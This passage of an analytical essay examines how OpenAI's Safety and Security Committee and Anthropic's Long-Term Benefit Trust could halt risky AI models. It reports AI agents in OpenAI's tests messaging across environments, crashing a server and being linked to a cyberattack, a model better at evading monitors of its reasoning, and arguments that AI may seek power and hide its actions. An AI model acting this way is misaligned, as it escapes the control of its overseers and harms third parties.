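The first committee was hardly independent of the people whose work it reviewed. OpenAI (2024) named four directors (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five senior employees, so Altman and people who worked for him held six of the nine seats. Two of the employees, Pachocki and Madry, had resigned on the day the old board dismissed Altman. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board.

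After the review, the board made the committee independent, without Altman as a member. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and that the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. That wording left unclear what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not.

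The committee's powers became clearer when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, and the committee remained part of the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both asked for commitments in return for not objecting to the restructuring. Under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Delaware obtained the same commitment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

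The committee can therefore be more cautious than OpenAI's written policy, which is useful when the policy is out of date. When the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in September 2026, it had not changed since April 2025. It did not mention the committee's new power or set out safeguards for models that reach the "Critical" level. Yet OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had just placed the company's model Astra at that level for cyberattack capability. Within 17 months of its last update, the framework lacked safeguards for one of OpenAI's own models, which is the weakness Rogoff saw in detailed rules.

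On safety and security issues, the memorandum also requires committee members and the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. Someone who followed this instruction perfectly would be the insulated delegate in the halt model.

Competitive pressure could still influence a sincere member, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A member who believes humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals could count falling behind as harm to the mission. The Foundation also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, which pays for its charitable work. If a long halt reduced the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would have about $20 billion less to spend on medical research and its other causes, and a member could count that as harm to the mission too.

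It is less clear whether the committee can halt training. Its express power to halt covers releases. The memorandum also describes the committee's oversight of "model development and deployment" and says it will have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. A training run that might produce a dangerous model would seem to be such an action. But the approval right depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published, and Not For Private Gain notes that the company has not explained which decisions it considers safety decisions.

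### What the attorneys general can do

Neither attorney general votes on models. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", and California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Both can make it harder for the appointer, here the nonprofit's board, to weaken the committee. The California Attorney General obtained these terms:

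- The nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.
- It must give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, or the loss of its own sole right to appoint the company's directors.
- The Attorney General may hire experts to examine those transactions at the nonprofit's expense.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter.
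- A San Francisco court will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These terms mostly require OpenAI to give notice, not to obtain consent. Notice still gives opponents time to organise, which is how Rogoff thought a central bank's charter could survive a hostile legislature. OpenAI may soon have to give notice, because it reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, which its own board can give up.

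The terms protect the committee's powers better than they protect its members. The memorandum sets no fixed term for members and does not require cause for removing them. It also has no equivalent of the Basel guidance that a bank should publicly announce the removal of its chief risk officer. Delaware's agreement includes advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover replacing the chair but perhaps not an ordinary member. A board that found the committee too strict could replace its members with more lenient people without changing its powers.

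An outside protector also has its own interests. A long halt would be expensive for California as well as for OpenAI. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The memorandum also records OpenAI's commitment to create jobs in California and keep its headquarters there.

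Some campaigners thought the state had been too trusting. After a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit because he had waited too long to file it, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, asking him to assess whether the Foundation's governance provided independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition also wanted him to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details of a contract with the company Cerebras from his office, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. If true, the allegation could matter a good deal, because Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information.

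Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The defendants are the company and the Foundation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The committee's outside protector is therefore suing the organisation the committee belongs to. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

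The lawsuit could strengthen the committee. Overruling it is now riskier for executives, because the state could use their refusal to obey a halt order as evidence. The lawsuit could also lead members to put fewer doubts in writing, since they may expect a court to read their notes. That would make it harder for outsiders to judge their decisions later.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," as quoted in Not For Private Gain. The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter added that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

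Kolter's testimony suited OpenAI's defence against Musk, but he gave it in court. The two delays he described are more than the safety structures at HBOS or Lehman are known to have achieved. The campaign called his account encouraging but noted that the public knows little about when and why the committee acted.

The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee. But Lohmann's override model also predicts no pushback when a delegate concedes just enough to avoid being overridden, so a committee that asked only for delays the executives would accept anyway could give the same testimony. Knowing how long the delays lasted, and whether the executives had wanted to release the models immediately, would be more informative.

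Asking for more data may be the committee's most practical power. Members can ask for it without declaring a model unsafe or accusing anyone of recklessness, and executives would find it awkward to refuse another test. But outsiders rarely see the delays this causes, so the delays do little to convince rivals that OpenAI will hold back.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its safety report on the second model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on 17 November. According to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was the first OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest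 safeguards yet.

A cautious delegate would have examined that release closely, but outsiders can't tell from the outcome alone who made either decision. Management normally decides on releases at OpenAI, so it could have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without an order from the committee. In the passages quoted from the system card, "we determined" could refer to management, its internal safety advisers or the committee. The committee did not block GPT-6.2 Astra, but its members might have insisted on extra safeguards or approved the release with little discussion. Outsiders who don't know which happened should not count either decision for or against the committee.

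The Hugging Face attack raises a different problem, because the decisions that led to it were about testing. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack followed within days.

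OpenAI could have halted at several of these points. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents, and the committee could not have called a halt over incidents it had not heard about. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but a committee would need help to decide which incidents deserved a halt.

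### Part-time members and overlapping boards

The committee may not have that help. All its members are part-time. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to dismiss the nonprofit's oversight role.

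On paper, the committee's parent nonprofit can get whatever support it reasonably needs. The company must give the nonprofit free access to its research, models and employees, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit board's decision prevails. A staff shortage would therefore suggest that the board had not asked for more people.

One reason the board might not ask is that almost the same people sit on the company's board. Until Christiano's appointment, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter sat on both boards, including Altman. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. Directors who serve on both boards must disregard shareholders' interests on safety matters, but they discuss funding and growth at other meetings. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on their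 duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Kolter has a better position. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors, but he has no vote. He can learn how a delay would affect customers without being responsible for the company's sales. This is roughly the combination recommended in the halt model.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

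Christiano led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's AI testing centre. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Like Kolter, he is only an observer on the company's board.

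The OpenAI Foundation said it chose him partly because he takes seriously the possibility of catastrophic risks from AI and has been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. It added that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". This is the closest match to Rogoff's proposal among known appointments at AI developers, because the Foundation publicly chose someone partly for his caution and gave him a share of the power to halt.

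The Foundation had also promised that by late October 2026 a second director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of this promise, but California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean someone already on the board when OpenAI signed. The deadline does not fully explain the choice of Christiano, because the Foundation could have met it with someone much less outspoken.

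In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he thinks the danger is close because AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, who could make further improvements. He thinks within six months this might bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade, and lead to systems far more capable than humans.

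Developers also train their systems to obtain as much reward as possible, which could lead the systems to seek power and hide their actions. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this possibility is not just theoretical. If developers build such capable systems without better alignment, he expects people to permanently lose control of them, and then most people could die. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

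He estimated a 4% risk over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. The figures imply that he expects the danger to grow, because if the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two is about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year.

In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano described the risk of an AI takeover in the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. This need not be a large change from the 4% figure from September, which was already proportionally closer to 10% (2.5 times as high) than to 1% (a quarter as high).

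### Whether he dislikes harm more or expects it more

These figures do not show that Christiano is conservative in Rogoff's sense, because he may just think harm is more likely, like Ben in the earlier example. If automated research turned out slower than Christiano fears, or alignment easier, his estimate should fall, and he might vote to release a model he would have halted before.

Christiano's recommendations also don't show that he gives unusual weight to the risk of an AI takeover. According to Patel, he thinks AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Someone with ordinary preferences would want a pause if they believed there was a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year. In September, Christiano put the risk at 4% for the year and called it unacceptable, but most people would probably say the same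 about a 4% chance of losing control permanently.

His argument for pausing now also depends on what a later halt could achieve. He worries that China could steal a very powerful system while American companies were still developing it, leaving them unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. In the halt model, such a theft moves f, the fraction of the danger that a halt removes, towards zero. Securing the research first would keep a later halt worthwhile.

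Christiano's lack of a financial stake could also make him look conservative. He has said that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and has none now, so he would not lose money if a halt lowered the company's value. His public record fits a high estimate of the risk, an ordinary dislike of catastrophe and little exposure to competitive pressure. This combination may be better than Rogoff's extra weight on harm, because he would have less reason to halt when the evidence was reassuring. Rivals would also be less certain that he would halt in a borderline case.

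An alarming risk estimate for the whole industry does not determine how he would vote on one model. Suppose a 10% annual risk were spread evenly over 20 major decisions by all developers. Each decision would carry a risk of about 0.5%, below society's 2% threshold in the close-race example. That threshold is based on damage 50 times as large as the loss from a delay. For a catastrophe that might kill most people, the threshold should be far lower, so he could still reasonably vote to halt.

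He can also do little alone. If the four members named in September 2024 all still serve, he has one vote in five, and under majority rule his vote matters mainly by changing which member holds the median position. The danger he describes would mostly arise during training and internal use, where the committee's powers are least clear. He gave the November interview as a private citizen, so his call for a pause is not the committee's policy.

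### Freedom to speak

A committee member who loses a vote can still resign and explain why. Executives who expect this will be more reluctant to ignore the member, much as the consequences of an override restrain a government. The threat is weaker if the member has agreed not to criticise the company or has got used to staying quiet.

Some people in AI safety expected the appointment to make Christiano less candid. One critic argued that associating with OpenAI had made safety researchers, including the critic and Christiano, act with less integrity. Others accepted that a director would soften his language, but still found the September statement stark compared with his earlier writing. The November interview was starker, so the appointment had not silenced him in its first ten weeks. But a director can criticise the whole industry more easily than he can criticise OpenAI. In September Christiano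 said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

Critics also asked about the agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. By their account, the standard agreement barred former staff from disparaging the company or interfering with its business relationships, and OpenAI could make a signatory's shares worthless for revealing the agreement. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and had not previously discussed it in public, though he disagreed with the critics' legal and practical analysis. One of the critics found his explanation reasonable. Because he owns no shares, OpenAI can no longer threaten him with losing them, but his earlier silence still raises some doubt about whether he would speak out against the company.

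Christiano himself wrote that people should judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is a better test than trust in any director.

### What embedded assessors could tell the committee

Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests, so people who may want to release a model control much of what its members hear. Outside assessors could give the committee a second source of information. On 16 November 2026, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors". The table is based on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

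| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
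| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second study, of monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.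 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. He pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is probably what a part-time committee most needs to know. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the programme as a retreat. OpenAI said it dismissed them over how they had shared information with outside safety researchers, so other employees may hesitate to speak freely to the assessors.

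Better information helps a committee with the developer's risk threshold more than one with society's. In the close-race example, suppose half of all models carry a 1% risk and half carry a 9% risk, but the committee cannot tell which are which, so each model appears to carry a 5% risk. A committee with society's threshold of 2% halts them all, and society loses 20 per model. A committee with the developer's threshold of 8% releases them all, and society's expected loss is 50 per model. If assessors could identify the dangerous models, both committees would halt only those, and the average loss would be 15.

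The assessors would therefore save society 5 per decision under the cautious committee and 35 under the lenient one. Outsiders who doubt that a committee is cautious have more reason to insist on thorough assessments.

The assessors' findings also have to reach the committee in time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. If the Safety and Security Committee serves as the independent board committee that the accord calls for, its members will see the assessors' reports. The members could also use the nonprofit's right to company resources to request access that the assessors lack.

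The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had published none by September 2026, and the first was due soon. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when and how the committee had delayed models, what staff and funding the committee had, and how the company had informed it of safety incidents. The length of each delay, and whether executives had opposed it, would be the best available evidence of how cautious the committee is.

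## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees are outsiders, and they choose most of the directors who supervise the company's executives. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would not lose money from a halt. However, they rarely vote on the halt decision itself, whereas OpenAI gave a committee the power to halt a release.

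Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale, and investors valued it at more than $1 trillion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* If a halt worries investors, the share price will now fall within minutes.

### Who could order a halt

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. In October 2024 the company announced that Jared Kaplan would replace Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan and McCandlish are two of Anthropic's seven co-founders, so neither was an outside check on management.

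A majority of Anthropic's seven directors could overrule the two executives and order a halt, because directors of a Delaware company supervise its management and can dismiss the chief executive. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the public filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Reuters did not report that this committee can halt a model without the rest of the board, a power OpenAI's committee has over releases.

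It therefore matters a great deal who controls the board. Most accounts give the trust four of the seven seats, but it doesn't fully control the fourth. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated news summary, explains that the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates another, whom the board's nominating committee must approve. The trust also needs the committee's consent to remove that director. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise noted that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the others. (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files before listing in the United States.)

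The founders are likely to control the nominating committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in that role, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board, so a founder can sit on the committee and help veto one of the trust's candidates.

| Seats | Who fills them | Directors |
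|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, if the vacant seat is the one that needs consent |
| One | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | Vacant in early October 2026 |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third whom the September draft of the prospectus did not name |

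Suppose the three directors whom the trust alone elects would vote to halt above a 2% risk, and the three whom the founders elect would vote to halt above 8%. The remaining director then has the deciding vote. If that director's threshold is 5%, the board halts above 5%.

The founders may not have to accept someone with a threshold of 5%. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force before the offering let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, leaving the seat empty would produce a three-to-three tie, which the chief executive would settle at 8%. The founders would then have little reason to approve anyone stricter than themselves, except to avoid the embarrassment of a long vacancy.

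Anthropic's board has already had a long vacancy. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, the company announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned 38 days later, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. During the vacancy, a halt opposed by both Amodeis would have needed the votes of all four other directors. One of those four, Yasmin Razavi, held a seat that earlier investors had filled, so an investors' representative could have blocked the halt.

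### What the trust can stop by itself

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October that the trust can block important company decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed (published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). But The Information, in a report on the founders' planned voting power, said the trust had only "one major formal power", electing most of the board. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

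The *Journal* is right about at least one kind of decision. Anthropic's policy requires the trust's approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. If the trustees refused, they would in effect be ordering a halt.

This veto has limits. The executives prepare the case, so they have some influence over whether it counts as relying on marginal risk. The requirement also comes from a policy that Anthropic revised several times in 2026. Even a very cautious trustee might approve the model, because a halt prevents little harm if rivals are about to release something equally dangerous.

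Anthropic also had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring most of the company's shares. The anonymous writer loops suggests this notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. A reporter could mistake the notice requirement for a veto if those directors usually follow the trustees' advice.

Other powers may be set out in two agreements that Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in October. One governs the trust, and the other, the Voting Agreement, could restrict which directors the trust may choose. On the public evidence, if Anthropic argues, without relying on marginal risk, that a model is safe, only the board can overrule the executives. The trustees can advise, object and replace the directors they appoint, but Anthropic might release the model before the new directors have read any test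 reports.

### The trustees and the directors they chose

In October 2026 the trust had four members, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in July, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.
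- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, helped to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

A fifth trustee seat was empty. According to Anthropic, the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Its executives therefore have some influence over the people who are supposed to supervise them independently.

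Most of the directors the trust has elected have run large organisations. Hastings co-founded Netflix, led it for over 25 years, and has served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to "addressing AI's societal challenges" as reasons for choosing him (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). Narasimhan's career may be the most useful for a halt decision, because drug companies sometimes have to stop an expensive trial when a treatment looks dangerous.

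None of this shows that the trustees or their directors dislike catastrophes more than Anthropic's founders do. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom", and Shah mentioned his experience of leading large scientific projects. Both are good reasons to appoint someone, but neither is concern about catastrophic risk, which the OpenAI Foundation gave as a reason for choosing Paul Christiano.

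Christiano was an early member of the trust, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* noted in 2023, but he has since left. Kingston quotes a commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, who worried that two AI safety experts might have left the trust without other safety experts replacing them. Shortly before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the trust represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well. Mowshowitz reached a similar view after reading the prospectus, calling the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

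Bernanke is a partial exception. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superhuman AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. His endorsement suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but it is little evidence of how much risk he would accept. He may be more like Ben in the earlier example, who expects harm more often, than like Ana, who weighs it more heavily.

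The founders are also unusually worried about AI for people in their position. Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned about AI escaping human control, and the prospectus stated that advanced systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks". A trustee with ordinary views might tolerate more risk before calling a halt than Amodei would if he felt no competitive pressure.

The trustees are distinctive because competitive pressure doesn't affect their own finances. Their single Class T share pays them nothing, and they cannot sell it. In the halt model, a delegate with ordinary views and no stake in sales makes better decisions than a very cautious one who feels competitive pressure. So the trust could be useful even if none of its members is conservative in Rogoff's sense.

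But the directors, not the trustees, vote on ordinary halts. Anthropic, like OpenAI's company, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described this as a way to let the board pursue all three at once. A director who wants to halt must weigh the lost profit, whereas members of OpenAI's committee must ignore it on safety questions.

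### One-year terms

Trustees serve one-year terms, and their fellow trustees decide who serves next. The executives therefore cannot dismiss a trustee they find too strict, which is better protection than Paul Moore had at HBOS. But the other trustees could drop the strictest member at the end of the year without showing cause. Federal Reserve governors have terms of up to 14 years, and Rogoff thought long terms might encourage patience.

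A trustee's next job can matter as much as the length of the term. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company beforehand, and his legal and diplomatic experience suited the job. Still, the move shows other trustees that Anthropic may offer them a senior post. A trustee who wants one has a reason to stay on good terms with management, even without owning shares. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave would largely remove this incentive.

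Cuéllar's departure left the trust with three members until Stubbs joined on 21 October. During those months, Anthropic prepared its offering and settled how much power the founders would keep.

The trustees hear about safety mainly from the company. *The Filing*, an essay on the programming site DEV Community, lists their rights as receiving regular safety briefings, requesting an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and approving the reviewers. If this is accurate, the trustees can get a second opinion without accusing anyone of hiding something. They would still need to know which claims to question, and a physicist, an economist, a health executive and a foreign policy expert may not spot a weak test of whether a model is deceiving its developers. The press accounts of the prospectus don't mention any staff who work only for the trustees, or what the trustees are paid.

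### How the founders could dissolve the trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders can abolish the trust if they all agree and win a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the trust's side wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

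Requiring all seven founders to agree makes dissolution difficult, because one dissenter can prevent it. If each founder had an 80% chance of supporting dissolution and decided independently, all seven would agree only about 21% of the time. But these founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, so they may well share a view. If each had a 95% chance of supporting dissolution instead, all seven would agree about 70% of the time.

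The shareholders' vote adds less protection than it seems to. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so outside investors may not need to support the change. Listed companies normally need weeks to hold such a vote, which is public. That delay could protect a short halt, because the tests might finish before the vote, but a six-month halt would give the founders plenty of time to hold one.

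The founders might never need to dissolve the trust, because the possibility alone could make its directors give way. The override worked this way in Lohmann's model, where the government never had to use it. A director who expected the founders and employees to unite against a six-month halt might ask for six weeks instead, and outsiders would then see a trust that nobody had ever overruled.

Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a public benefit corporation allows its directors to put the public ahead of profit but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust is meant to add that accountability by letting people without a financial interest choose and remove the directors.

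The company also wanted to avoid a sudden crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. That November, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, thought the aim was stability but believed a similar crisis could still happen at Anthropic.

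She seems right, because directors can still dismiss a chief executive even if the trustees who elected them cannot. The extra step is valuable because it makes a hasty dismissal less likely, but it also slows down a justified halt.

Having a way to dissolve the trust is also defensible, because trustees choose their own successors and a trust that had become incompetent or captured might otherwise last indefinitely. Other delegates need an override for the same reason. The prospectus describes its arrangements for ending the trust's special share as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But the people who can dissolve the trust are the people it is supposed to restrain. Dissolution would be safer if it also required the consent of someone outside the company, such as Delaware's attorney general, or could take effect only after a year.

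### Founders' votes and employees' shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and they separate votes from money. The table combines the descriptions by NDTV Profit and Mowshowitz.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain special matters | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
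| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the trust's directors | No |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. All the other voting shareholders together have 49.9% of the vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can outvote them on general matters.

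This protects a cautious management from its investors. If the founders decided on a long halt, angry shareholders could not vote them out. The prospectus also warns buyers that the company may give up or delay commercial opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. This warning is close to asking investors to accept a halt rule before they invest, which might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. However, the Class F share does not protect a cautious director from the founders.

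Anthropic's founders have a lot to lose from a halt. NPR reports that each has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and they have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. If a halt lowered the share price by a tenth, a founder with a $20 billion stake would lose $400 million of the $4 billion they planned to keep, and their charities would lose $1.6 billion. The pledge reduces the founders' selfish reason to continue development, but they still have a reason to protect the money going to charity.

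The same applies to the whole company. About 20% of Anthropic's shares are now set aside for public benefit through founders' and employees' pledges and a new company fund, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). At a $1 trillion valuation, those shares are worth about $200 billion, as much as the OpenAI Foundation's stake. People who sincerely want to do good with that money could convince themselves that a release is justified.

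Employees may put even more pressure on a halt committee or board. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A halt that lowered the share price by 5% would reduce the average employee's holdings by about $2.2 million on paper. If the estimate includes the founders' shares, the average for other employees would be much lower, and holdings differ widely between early and recent staff. Employees can apply this pressure by voting with the founders against the trust or by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's employees did.

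Other factors may make employees more willing to accept a halt. They could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and those who have already sold enough to be financially comfortable have less to fear from a halt. Many employees also joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Mowshowitz adds that the votes attached to employees' Class E shares depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the most generous employees have the most say. It is hard to predict whether they would side with the trust or with the founders.

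Anthropic's finances could also weigh for or against a halt. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. It must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. That averages roughly $1 billion a week, whether or not development halts. However, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the offering added more, so it could afford a delay of a few months.

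The balance of power will change if the founders leave. Their special share starts to lapse once two or fewer of them, or their successors, remain in Founder LLC. The board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, so that nobody can replace most of the directors in one year. Directors elected by the trust would then be much harder to intimidate. But Mowshowitz expects this change to come well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world, and so after the most important halt decisions.

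### Has the trust ever delayed a model?

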